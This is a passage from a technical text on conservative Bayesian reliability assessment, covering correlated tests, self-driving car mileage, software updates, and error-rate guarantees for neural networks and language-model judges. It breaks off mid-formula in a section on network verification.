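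Such a correlation would show up in a run of failures but not in a clean record. If the test generator produces only easy demands, or the oracle misses failures, the results look like those of an excellent program.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for this with one extra quantity, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If the pfd is x, the probability that n tests all succeed is

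(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

Setting λ equal to x gives (1 − x)ⁿ, as for independent tests. For a small x and a larger λ, the n tests provide about as much evidence as (1 − λ)n independent ones. More tests can therefore make up for a known, moderate correlation. With λ = 0.5, supporting a pfd of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes about 92,000 tests instead of 46,000. But with λ = 1, the program fails either every test or none, so the expression is 1 − x for any n, and all the tests together provide only as much evidence as one.

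Assessors rarely know λ, so Salako and Zhao ask only for the probability that the tests are positively correlated. The least favourable prior assigns all of that probability to a program with λ = 1 and a pfd just above the claimed bound. The table applies their formula to an assessor who is 75% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim 10⁻⁴. In the last column, the assessor is instead 75% confident that the program is fault-free.

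| Failure-free tests | Confidence in 10⁻⁴, independence certain | With a 1% doubt about independence | With the same doubt, program possibly fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

In the third column, confidence eventually collapses as successful tests accumulate. A program with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ would probably fail at least once in a million tests, so perfectly correlated tests of a worse program explain a perfect record better. A fault-free program explains it just as well, which is why confidence in the last column levels off instead of collapsing. For the monitor, which has a 91% probability of being fault-free, any doubt above about 0.9% keeps confidence in a small pfd below 99%, however many tests succeed.

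In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao report an even stronger effect. After 100,000 failure-free tests, an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can claim a pfd of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence. If the assessor instead gives positive correlation a 0.35% probability and rules out fault-free software, the pfd they can claim is 0.1, about 2,000 times worse. Negative correlation, where failures and successes alternate more than chance would suggest, has almost no effect, because a long run without failures is evidence against it.

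A few failures can help an assessor who never claimed that the software was free of faults. One failure among many successes proves that the tests were not perfectly correlated, so confidence can then grow towards certainty. But Salako and Zhao also found that each extra failure greatly increases the number of successes required.

Reducing the doubt usually takes less effort than running more tests. For example, the assessor can put known faults into a copy of the program and see whether the test equipment detects them. Suppose a 1% chance remains that the monitor has a fault the equipment could not have revealed. The clean record is no evidence against such a fault, so the bound for 100 demands at the plant rises from 0.035% to about 1.1%.

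### A separate worst case for each question

If an assessor uses the worst-case prior for one question to answer a different one, the result will be too optimistic, as the example of fault-freeness showed. With self-driving cars, this mistake can change whether a fleet appears safe enough.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* treats each mile as a demand and a fatality as a failure. It takes its human benchmark from a study by the RAND Corporation, which used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The assessor wants 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as that. Its developers aimed for a car 100 times safer, and the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. For this question, the least favourable prior puts the other 10% just above the human rate. If θ is the prior confidence, p the human rate and ε the developers' goal, the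 number of fatality-free miles required is

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

This gives 69 million miles, compared with 275 million in the RAND study, which used no prior. With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement is 476 million. A conservative analysis can therefore require fewer or more miles than one without a prior, depending on the assessor's prior confidence. No number of miles without a fatality can support a rate below ε, because the assessor has stated no beliefs about such rates.

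Now suppose a regulator asks for the expected fatality rate on the next mile. The least favourable prior for that question puts the 10% at a rate of roughly 1/n, which falls as the mileage grows. After ten million clean miles, that rate is about ten times the human rate. An assessor who used this prior to answer the original question would report 96% confidence in human-level safety instead of the correct 91%, and would approve the car. After 100 million miles, this prior puts the 10% slightly below the human rate, so the assessor would report complete certainty instead of 96%.

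The opposite mistake, using the prior from the confidence question to calculate the expected rate, is just as bad. After ten million miles, that prior gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, but the worst expected rate is 4.0 × 10⁻⁹. Neither mistake can be detected from the data, so the only protection is to repeat the minimisation for the exact quantity the decision depends on.

### Failure records without the type of failure

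Self-driving cars often contain a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can err by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). Some logs record that an error occurred but not which kind. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) investigates whether an assessor can use such a log safely by always assuming the worst.

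The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total error probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision. The missing detail makes no difference as long as there are no errors. The monitor then makes one error, after a run of error-free decisions long enough to give 95% confidence in some bound. The table shows how many more error-free decisions would restore the 95% confidence when the first run was about 9 × 10¹¹ decisions long.

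| What the assessor knows | Further clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| An error occurred, type unknown | About 10¹⁰ |
| The type, and that each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10¹³ |
| The type, and a lower limit only on the total error probability | No number is enough |

So the assessor with the less detailed log reaches the more optimistic conclusion. Suppose the error was a false positive. If the log doesn't record the type of error, an accurate monitor is unlikely to have made it but could have. If the log does record the type, the assessor must consider accurate monitors that only ever make false negatives, and these could not have made this error. The partial prior permits all the probability of accuracy to lie with such monitors, so the error can reduce confidence in the monitor's accuracy to zero.

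Setting a minimum probability for each type of error rules out this extreme case. But if the minimum is 10⁻¹⁵, a false positive from an accurate monitor would still be so surprising that about 10¹³ clean decisions would be needed to outweigh it.

An assessor who has only the poor log can still get a safe answer by calculating the result for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest. For two errors, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. Salako and Muhammad prove that this method is conservative.

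Recording the type is hard. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers then have to simulate what the car would have done if the monitor had not braked, and the accuracy of the label depends on the accuracy of the simulation. The error rates in the example are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not derive them from accident rates for whole vehicles.

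### A new version that should be better

Few products stay unchanged long enough to build up such records, so regulators often accept comparisons with an older product. American rules let some medical devices onto the market if they are "substantially equivalent" to one already sold, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) expresses such a comparison as a probability c that the new system's pfd is no higher than the old one's. If the old pfd is known to be a, the chance that the new system fails on its first demand is at most 1 − (1 − a)c. For an old pfd of 10⁻⁴ and 99% confidence in the comparison, the bound is about 1%, a hundred times the old pfd. As with the earlier bounds, nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the new system's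 pfd is higher.

Testing the new version can lower the figure, but the assessor needs a prior for the calculation. Littlewood and colleagues found that using the distribution that described the old version is optimistic, even when the new version is certain to be better.

Suppose the old program had a 90% chance of being fault-free and a 10% chance of having a pfd of 0.01. The developers make a change that would keep a fault-free program fault-free and would reduce a faulty program's pfd to 0.001. The new version then passes 1,000 tests.

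| | Using the old distribution | Using the improved one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure on a demand, before testing | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Chance that a faulty program passes 1,000 tests | 0.004% | 37% |
| Chance of failure on the next demand, after passing | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The change made the fault less harmful but much harder to find. Under the old distribution, 1,000 tests would almost certainly have exposed a fault. That is no longer true, so using the old distribution gives an answer about 800 times too low. An assessor who is sure of an improvement should allow the new pfd to be anywhere between zero and the old value, and search that range for the least favourable prior.

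A record of steady improvement is not enough to show that a system is safe. Companies that test self-driving cars count *disengagements*, the occasions when a human driver takes over, and the number per mile has tended to fall. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives several reasons not to treat this trend as evidence of safety. Nervous drivers take over unnecessarily, and the car and driver may both miss a danger that passes without harm. As the car improves, drivers may also pay less attention or trust it too much, which reduces disengagements without making the car safer.

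A downward trend in failures doesn't mean that every update is an improvement. The decision to release a car concerns its latest version. If that version is much worse than the previous one, a forecast based on the trend won't change until that version starts to fail.

### The same system in a new setting

A car that has driven safely in one city may meet different weather, roads and traffic in another. The 2020 analysis of self-driving cars treats this move like a software update. The assessor states how confident they are that the fatality rate in the new city is no higher than in the old one.

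Suppose the car has completed the 69 million fatality-free miles that gave 95% confidence in human-level safety in the first city. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million miles there, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what the first city required because the assessor had 90% confidence there that the car met the developers' goal, and for the new city has only the weaker 80% confidence that it is no more dangerous than the first.

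More driving in the first city helps only up to a point. At 99% confidence in the comparison, the published formula requires no miles in the second city once the car has driven about 93 million in the first. But after about 14 billion miles in the first city, the formula again requires some in the second. By then the record is so good that it favours a rate far below the developers' goal. In the least favourable prior, such a rate occurs only if the comparison is wrong, which has a 1% chance, and the first city is extraordinarily safe for this car while the second is not.

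Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to a car that stays in one city while winter turns to summer. They justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter by noting that difficult scenarios make up 14% of driving scenarios in winter and 9% in summer. For each season separately, the assessor is 80% confident that the probability of failure per scenario is at most 10⁻⁴, and wants to claim a bound of 10⁻³ for summer.

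They report that, with 200 failure-free summer scenarios, conservative confidence in the claim rises from 0.844 with no winter evidence to about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off because more winter driving cannot remove the doubt about how the two seasons compare.

These figures appear too high for the assumptions given. The prior in the table below, for example, has four possibilities, and every 10⁻³ in it, for winter or summer, stands for the same value just above 10⁻³.

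| Probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 0 | 10⁻³ |
| 10% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

It satisfies all three of the assessor's statements, yet Bayes' rule gives a confidence of only 0.827 without winter evidence and 0.847 with it. The true worst-case confidence cannot be higher than these values. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof of their theorem, so their calculation may include an unstated condition. Until they clarify this, an assessor should not rely on the size of the gain they report. Winter evidence still helps in this example, but by two percentage points instead of more than five.

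### Wider use in stages

A company that cannot drive 69 million miles before launch might start with a few cars and add more as their record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed this approach, called "bootstrapping". As Salako and Muhammad describe it, the assessor conservatively estimates the chance of failure-free operation over a limited future period and uses that estimate to set the size of the next stage.

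To apply this to the self-driving car, suppose each stage covers the same distance as all the driving before it, and there have been no fatalities so far. The assessor again has some prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers were in 2013. The table compares the highest possible chance of a fatality in the next stage with the chance that human drivers would cause at least one over the same distance.

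| Clean miles so far, and miles in the next stage | Car, 90% prior confidence | Car, 50% prior confidence | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.6% | 17.2% | 1.1% |
| 10 million | 2.7% | 17.2% | 10.3% |
| 100 million | 3.7% | 18.1% | 66% |

With 90% prior confidence, the car needs about 2.5 million clean miles before doubling its mileage carries less risk than human driving, compared with about 17 million at 50% confidence. If the human fatality rate were lower than in 2013 and the developers' goal were still 100 times stricter than that rate, both thresholds would rise in proportion.

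The comparison makes sense only if the company stops after the first fatality, because a dangerous car left on the road could cause many more. It also doesn't justify the first million miles, which need another safeguard, such as a human driver ready to take over, but then the record measures the safety of the car and driver together.

Companies have driven distances on this scale, and Waymo had passed 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020. But companies usually update their cars during testing and move them to new places, so such a total combines several versions and settings. To count all those miles, the assessor needs the comparisons described above and must account for any doubts about them. A simple safety system that can stop the car without machine learning is one way to limit those doubts. If that system prevents most accidents and stays the same, changes elsewhere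 in the car may matter less.

With 90% prior confidence, a single fatality would raise the mileage needed for 95% confidence in human-level safety from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. Human drivers would cause about 17 deaths over that distance. The increase is this large because the partial prior allows a safe car to have a fatality rate as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, at which even one death would be almost impossible. A company that expects its cars to be involved in some fatal accidents therefore needs evidence before launch of how low the rate could realistically be.

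## State a learned component's error rate and weigh the evidence from training

A company that expects its cars to have some fatal accidents cannot claim that they are fault-free, and most developers of trained components are in the same position. A *neural network* turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as "person" or "no person", by a long calculation that depends on thousands to billions of numbers called *parameters*. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels that people have given to a set of examples. Developers rarely have a full specification against which to prove the network correct, and nearly every network makes some mistakes on new inputs. The assessor therefore needs a prior belief about how often the network makes mistakes.

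### From error rate to pfd

*Generalisation error* is the probability that a trained network errs on an input drawn from the operational profile. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, define it as a sum over all possible inputs x:

G = Σ O(x) × w(x),

where O(x) is the probability of meeting x in real use, and w(x) is 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If each input is one demand and every wrong answer counts as a failure, this is exactly the pfd.

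As an example with invented numbers, suppose a camera photographs a level crossing before each train arrives, and a network decides whether the track is clear.

| Conditions | Share of demands | Error rate | Contribution to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 89% | 0.1% | 0.089% |
| Night | 10% | 1% | 0.100% |
| Fog | 1% | 20% | 0.200% |
| All | 100% | | 0.389% |

The pfd is about 3.9 × 10⁻³, and fog accounts for half of it despite being rare.

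Some errors are harmless. If the network reports an obstacle on a clear track, the train just stops unnecessarily. If only one error in ten is dangerous, the pfd for collisions is 3.9 × 10⁻⁴. Counting every error as dangerous gives a safe upper limit on the pfd, as long as every dangerous failure involves a wrong answer.

The assessor also has to define what counts as one demand. If the system examines 100 video frames per train, the assessor cannot calculate the pfd per train from the error rate per frame alone, because errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together.

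### Splitting the error into three parts

For conventional software, good development practice could support some confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is exactly zero. Zhao and colleagues look for something similar in machine learning by splitting the generalisation error into three parts.

The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on the task. It is above zero if the input doesn't determine the answer, for example when fog hides whatever is on the track. The *approximation error* is the difference between the Bayes error and the error rate of the best network the chosen architecture allows. The *estimation error* is the difference between that network's error rate and the error rate of the network that training produced.

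Suppose no classifier could achieve an error rate below 0.10% at the level crossing, and the best network of the chosen design would achieve 0.25%. The 0.39% then consists of a Bayes error of 0.10%, an approximation error of 0.15% and an estimation error of 0.14%.

Each part corresponds to a stage of development. When developers define the task and collect data, they can look for ambiguous cases and estimate the Bayes error. The choice of architecture affects the approximation error, and training affects the estimation error. Zhao and colleagues consider the last two reducible and see eliminating them as the ultimate goal of all work on a safety-critical network. They compare this with Rushby's reading of the DO-178C guidelines as evidence of possible perfection. An assessor might then have some confidence that both reducible parts are zero, leaving only the Bayes error.

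### Why the comparison with fault-free software fails

Even if both reducible parts were zero, the claim would be much weaker than a claim of fault-freeness, which holds for any number of demands and still holds if their mix changes. A level-crossing network at its 0.10% floor would have a 63% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 demands. The floor also depends on the operational profile, and could rise to nearly 1% if fog became ten times as common. Better training cannot lower the floor, though adding a radar might.

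An estimation error of exactly zero is also hard to believe. Zhao and colleagues point to research on training methods that find the best possible solution, but that means the best fit to the training examples, and a network can fit those perfectly and still do badly on new inputs. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by disrupting how a network's internal representation groups images of the same class. The network still classified all its training images correctly but could no longer classify new ones.

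Developers who train the same architecture several times usually get networks with slightly different error rates. Only the lowest rate could be the best the architecture allows, so the networks with higher rates must have some estimation error. The network with the lowest rate probably has some too.

The product-line argument for conventional software started from many earlier products that had never failed. Developers of image classifiers have no comparable set of products, because a test of a few thousand images exposes errors in almost every classifier.

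What remains usable is a statement with two numbers:

P(G ≤ ε) = θ.

The assessor assigns probability θ to the error rate being at most ε. Zhao and colleagues include this among the partial priors that conservative Bayesian inference can use. It closely resembles quasi-fault-freeness, so the assessor again has to state the expected number of demands.

### What a held-out test can show

The most direct evidence for ε is a test on examples that the developers kept out of training. The test-length formula applies unchanged, so about 46,000 correct answers support an error rate of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence. The same result also supports an error rate of 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence or 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 99.99%.

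A learned component will often make some errors in such a test, and each error raises the number of examples needed. Showing that the error rate is below 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes about 66,000 examples if the component makes one error and about 201,000 if it makes ten. Many standard image benchmarks have only 10,000 test images, so even a perfect score on one can show only that the error rate is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence.

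The examples must also be independent. A camera that records 25 frames a second collects 50,000 frames in 33 minutes, but they might show only a handful of trains and one kind of weather.

Wrong labels can make the measured error rate too high or too low. If 0.5% of the labels in a test of 50,000 images are wrong, a flawless network will appear to make 250 errors. Reviewers can easily correct this by rechecking every image where the network and the label disagree. Errors are much harder to notice when the network and the label are wrong in the same way. Suppose the people who label the images routinely overlook pedestrians in dark clothes at night, and the network has learned to do the same. If such images make up 0.2% of demands, the measured error rate could be zero while the true rate is twenty times the 10⁻⁴ target.

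To find these shared mistakes, someone has to relabel a random sample of the images where the network and the label agree, preferably using better information, such as data from a second sensor. Showing that they are rarer than 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes another 46,000 images.

A test set also loses value each time the developers use it to choose between networks. If they test 100 networks and keep one with a perfect score, they have had 100 chances to be misled. To keep the total chance at 1%, they can allow each network only a 0.01% chance, which doubles the number of examples needed to about 92,000. This assumes that they built all 100 networks before looking at any results.

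If developers use each score to design the next network, the worst case requires far more test examples. With 100 rounds and 1,000 possible scores per round, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of scores, each of which could lead to a different final network. Allowing for all of them takes about seven million examples. Few developers would use a test set that aggressively, but an assessor who doesn't know how often they used it can't tell how many fewer examples would be enough. Testing the final network once on a fresh test set avoids the problem.

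The assessor can't use the 99% confidence level directly as θ, their belief about this particular network. Even if they accept 99% as a starting point, they should subtract their other doubts. With 2% for an unrepresentative test set and 1% for shared labelling mistakes, θ would be 96%. The assessor also can't count the same test later as failure-free operation, because it has already contributed to the prior.

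### A guarantee from the training examples

Holding examples back for testing leaves fewer for training. *Generalisation bounds* avoid this by using the training examples to calculate an upper limit on the network's error rate. But the network was chosen because it fits those examples, which is much like the problem with the reused test set. A bound therefore has to allow for every network that training could have produced.

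One of the simplest does so by counting bits. Before seeing the examples, the developers fix a code that describes each possible network h by a string of L(h) bits, where no string is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all networks is at most 1.

Now take one network whose true error rate is greater than ε. The probability that it classifies n random examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). Let δ be the total risk of being misled that the assessor will accept, and give each network a share of it equal to δ × 2^(−L(h)). Setting e^(−εn) equal to that share and solving for ε gives

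ε = (L(h) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The shares add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every network that makes no errors on the examples has a true error rate no higher than its own ε, whichever one training produces.

With L = 0, this is the formula for a held-out test, where the network was fixed in advance. Each additional bit increases the number of examples required for an error rate of 10⁻⁴ by about 6,900. The table shows the totals at 99% confidence.

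| Length of the network's description | Examples needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 0 bits (fixed in advance) | 46,000 |
| 80 bits | 600,000 |
| 1,000 bits | 7 million |
| 1 million bits | 6.9 billion |

A network with a million parameters at four bits each would need four million bits without further compression, so guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10⁻⁴ would take nearly 28 billion examples.

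Most networks make some errors on their training examples. For that case, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give a standard bound. If r is the error rate on the training examples, the true error rate is at most

r + √[(L(h) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

*PAC-Bayes* bounds, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, extend the idea to probability distributions over networks. They replace the code length with a measure of how far the distribution after training has moved from one fixed beforehand. That earlier distribution is also called a prior, but it doesn't have to express anyone's belief. The bound is valid for any prior the developers choose without using the examples, although a poor choice makes it weak.

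The square root makes the bound looser than necessary when errors are rare. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, derive a bound of r + K + √(2rK), where K is the allowance for the training process divided by n. With no training errors (r = 0), this bound equals K, which falls in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n.

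### The tightest results so far

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies a compression bound to language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. Training left the parameters of existing judges, up to eight billion in each, unchanged and adjusted only a small add-on called an *adaptor*. For one of the largest judges, the smallest adaptor had 32 two-bit numbers and a 16-bit scale factor, or 80 bits in all. The original parameters do not count towards the code length, provided that nobody used the adaptor's training examples to choose them.

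With 300,567 examples and 95% confidence, the square-root formula adds only about one percentage point to that adaptor's training error. Lamb and colleagues used a tighter formula, and their best guarantee on this dataset was an error rate of at most 16.9%, for another judge with a similarly small adaptor. That judge got 16.2% of separate test examples wrong.

A developer who chose the adaptor with the best guarantee would have picked the small one, which made more mistakes than a more conventional adaptor for the same judge. The conventional adaptor had a test error of 14.1%, but adaptors of that kind took between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe, and the bound on their error was a useless 100%. Most of the difference in test error arose because the small adaptor could represent fewer changes to the judge, which is an approximation error in the sense used above.

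For images, Göring and colleagues instead used the internal representation of DINOv2, a network that other researchers had already trained on other images. Their classifier gives a new image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in that representation. Because the representation was fixed in advance, a held-out test is enough to guarantee a maximum error rate for this classifier. The guarantee allows for their having tried several numbers of neighbours. They also certified networks that they trained from scratch by adding the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier, the rate at which it disagreed with the network, and the rate at which the network's answers changed when they left out a fifth of the training data, with a statistical margin for each. The best guarantees were error rates of at most 2.6% for handwritten digits and 12.4% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs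 in ten classes.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) bounds the error of 30 existing networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The method divides the space of possible images into regions and uses the number of examples in each to calculate the bound. For digit classifiers, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports bounds that do not grow with the number of parameters.

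| Task and source | Measured error | Guaranteed error | Guarantee as a multiple of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed representation (Göring and colleagues) | 0.9% | 1.4% | 140 |
| Handwritten digits (*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*) | 0.8–1.0% | 8.8–9.4% | about 900 |
| Safety of answers (Lamb and colleagues) | 16.2% | 16.9% | 1,690 |
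| ImageNet, fixed representation (Göring and colleagues) | 20.9% | 23.1% | 2,310 |
| ImageNet, unmodified network (Than and Phan) | 20% | 30% | 3,000 |

All these guarantees are far above 10⁻⁴. In three of the five rows, though, the guarantee is close to the measured error, so a tighter proof would hardly lower it. The classifiers make too many errors on these tasks. Some of those errors may come from ambiguous images or wrong labels, and a component with a narrower job could make far fewer.

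But the samples would still be too small. Göring and colleagues used about 10,000 images to evaluate the nearest-neighbour classifiers. Their formula would give even a classifier that made no errors on those images a guarantee of about 0.14%, fourteen times the target.

Some of the methods that give the tightest bounds are also close to ordinary testing. García-Pérez and colleagues note that the popular approach of using part of the data to choose the prior becomes equivalent to a held-out test on tasks like CIFAR-10. They consider PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. Lamb and colleagues found their bound most useful when labelled examples were scarce. With about 800 or 1,300 examples, a conventional test gave a tighter guarantee than their bound if roughly a tenth of the examples were held out. With 29,000 examples, holding out about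 1% was enough.

For text-generating language models with billions of parameters, Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds yet. These limit the average loss per *token* (a word or piece of a word), which depends on how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This loss cannot serve as ε, because a low average loss doesn't show how often a whole answer is wrong.

An assessor who needs an ε near 10⁻⁴ must therefore rely on a large held-out test. A generalisation bound is more useful when an error rate of several per cent is tolerable and labels are expensive.

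### Variation between training runs

Training usually involves chance, for example in the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Developers can repeat it with different random seeds and compare the resulting networks. If 59 runs all produced networks known to meet ε, the assessor would have 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs with that method do. This is the product-line argument again, except that new "products" are easy to produce. The argument helps if the company will retrain the network every month and cannot repeat the full test each time.

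For a network that already exists, its own test results are more direct evidence. The spread between runs also doesn't measure the uncertainty about a single network's error rate. García-Pérez and colleagues, who repeated some experiments with ten seeds, warn that the resulting intervals are unrelated to the confidence level of their bounds. Part of the spread may come from test sampling rather than training. If networks with the same 1% error rate were each tested on a separate random set of 10,000 images, their measured error rates would have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

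Repeated training runs can support a claim about the network being assessed if the assessor compares the networks' individual answers. Suppose a second network has passed a large test, and the two networks disagree on at most a fraction d of inputs. The assessed network can be wrong only where the second is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the second network's error rate plus d. Göring and colleagues use this step in their bound for networks trained from scratch. Measuring d requires inputs from the operational profile but no labels. To support a claimed error rate of about 10⁻⁴, however, d must also be of that order, and showing this again takes tens of thousands of inputs.

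Agreement between training runs is weak evidence on its own that the answers are right, because all the runs use the same training examples and labels. If none of the examples shows a person on the track in snow, all twenty networks may classify the track as clear when someone is on it. If the developers choose the best of twenty runs by its test score, they have reused the test set. Supporting an error rate of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence then takes about 76,000 error-free examples instead of 46,000.

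### Standards for the learning process

Under traditional standards, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. This doesn't work for a neural network, because no particular parameter implements "detect a person in the dark". Industry bodies have therefore begun to write process standards for learning.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach *learning assurance*. In the second issue of its concept paper, from 2024, EASA extends the usual development process with steps for managing data, training the network and verifying the result, and asks applicants for quantified bounds on generalisation. MLEAP, a study EASA commissioned, reported in 2024 on how to judge whether data are complete and representative and whether a model is robust and will generalise. In late 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

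The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft systems that use machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue more quickly than a full international standard.

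The earlier objection to DO-178C also applies to the learning standards, since nobody has shown what error rate follows from meeting a list of objectives. DO-178C is at least supported by decades of flights, but the learning standards are too new for that. These newer standards are better used to support θ than to set ε. For example, an audit might confirm that the test data came from the intended operating conditions, that independent people labelled it, and that the developers opened the test set only once. That could justify reducing the 3% subtracted above for unrepresentative data and shared labelling mistakes, but it would not show that the network errs on fewer than one demand in 10,000.

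### When the inputs change

All the evidence so far concerns inputs from one operational profile. Suppose the railway installs the level-crossing network in a valley where 10% of demands occur in fog, 10% at night and 80% in clear daylight. The network has not changed, but its error rate rises from 0.39% to 2.2%.

If no input becomes more than c times as common, each term in the sum for G grows by at most a factor of c, and so does the total. Fog became ten times as common in the valley, so the error rate there could not exceed 3.9%. An assessor could state a probability that c stays below some value and add the remaining doubt to 1 − θ. But this bound fails for inputs that never occurred under the old profile, such as a new type of vehicle, because c is then infinite.

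A single average can also hide a serious weakness. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tests a network that detects people in road scenes.

| Conditions | People in the images | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

In fog, the network detected five of only 22 people, some of whom may have been in the same image, so its true detection rate there is very uncertain. This poor result barely affects the overall detection rate, which would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points if the network had missed all 22. Herd and colleagues therefore keep a separate estimate, with its own uncertainty, for each combination of conditions. An assessor can then combine the estimates using the proportions expected at a new site, or forbid operation in conditions with too little evidence.

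New data may require a new guarantee even if the task stays the same. Göring and colleagues rebuilt their nearest-neighbour classifier for ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs for the same 1,000 classes. The measured error was 37.5% and the guarantee was 43.0%, compared with 20.9% and 23.1% on ImageNet. Measured error may have risen partly because the smaller collection gave the classifier fewer labelled neighbours per class. They attribute the wider margin between measured and guaranteed error to the harder setting, but they used only 2,000 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images for evaluation, and a sample that small is enough to explain the whole 5.5-point margin.

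The guarantees for language-model judges have the same limitation. They hold for answers from one model with fixed settings, fixed instructions and a fixed mix of user requests. Lamb and colleagues state that their work does not cover changes to any of these, so a routine update to the model being judged can invalidate the guarantee even if the judge stays the same.

An attacker can invalidate a claimed error rate even if the weather, the users and the model stay the same. The error rate is the chance of a wrong answer on a *random* input, and an attacker chooses the input. If the error rate is 10⁻⁴, an attacker with a copy of the network needs about 10,000 random tries, on average, to find an input it gets wrong. If the network is deterministic and the attacker can submit exactly that input, the network will fail every time. Searches guided by the network's parameters can be much faster.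 In the physical world, the attacker also needs an error that persists through small changes in light and viewing angle. Proofs of robustness can rule out some of these attacks near particular inputs.

A fault-free program has no failing input for an attacker to find, which is another reason a small ε is a weaker claim than a pfd of zero. Lamb and colleagues allow the certified mix of requests to include attacks, and one of their four datasets does. The guarantee then covers future attacks only if they come from the same distribution, and an attacker who learns which requests the judge catches has an incentive to try different ones.

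## Weigh formal verification of a neural network and compute the result

*Neural network verifiers* are programs that try to prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a chosen region. These robustness proofs can rule out some attacks, and they are the nearest equivalent of the formal proofs that supported confidence in the shutdown program. To turn the results into a prior belief about the error rate, an assessor has to know how many real demands fall inside the proved regions and whether the installed network behaves like the one in the proof.

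### What a verifier proves

A verification task consists of a network, a region of inputs and a requirement on the output. For an image classifier, the region is usually the set of images close to one photograph. A *radius* of 2/255 means that each colour value may differ from the original by at most two of the 255 brightness steps. The requirement is that the network gives the same answer for every image in the region, a property called *local robustness*.

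For some tasks, verification can cover much larger regions of inputs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only five inputs, such as the positions and speeds of the aircraft, so a verifier can check a rule over a wide range of encounters.

### Bounding a network with two neurons

A *neuron* adds up its weighted inputs, and in many networks it then replaces a negative result with zero. Suppose a network controls a valve using one sensor reading x, which lies between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, and its output y is the difference between them:

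h₁ = max(0, x)

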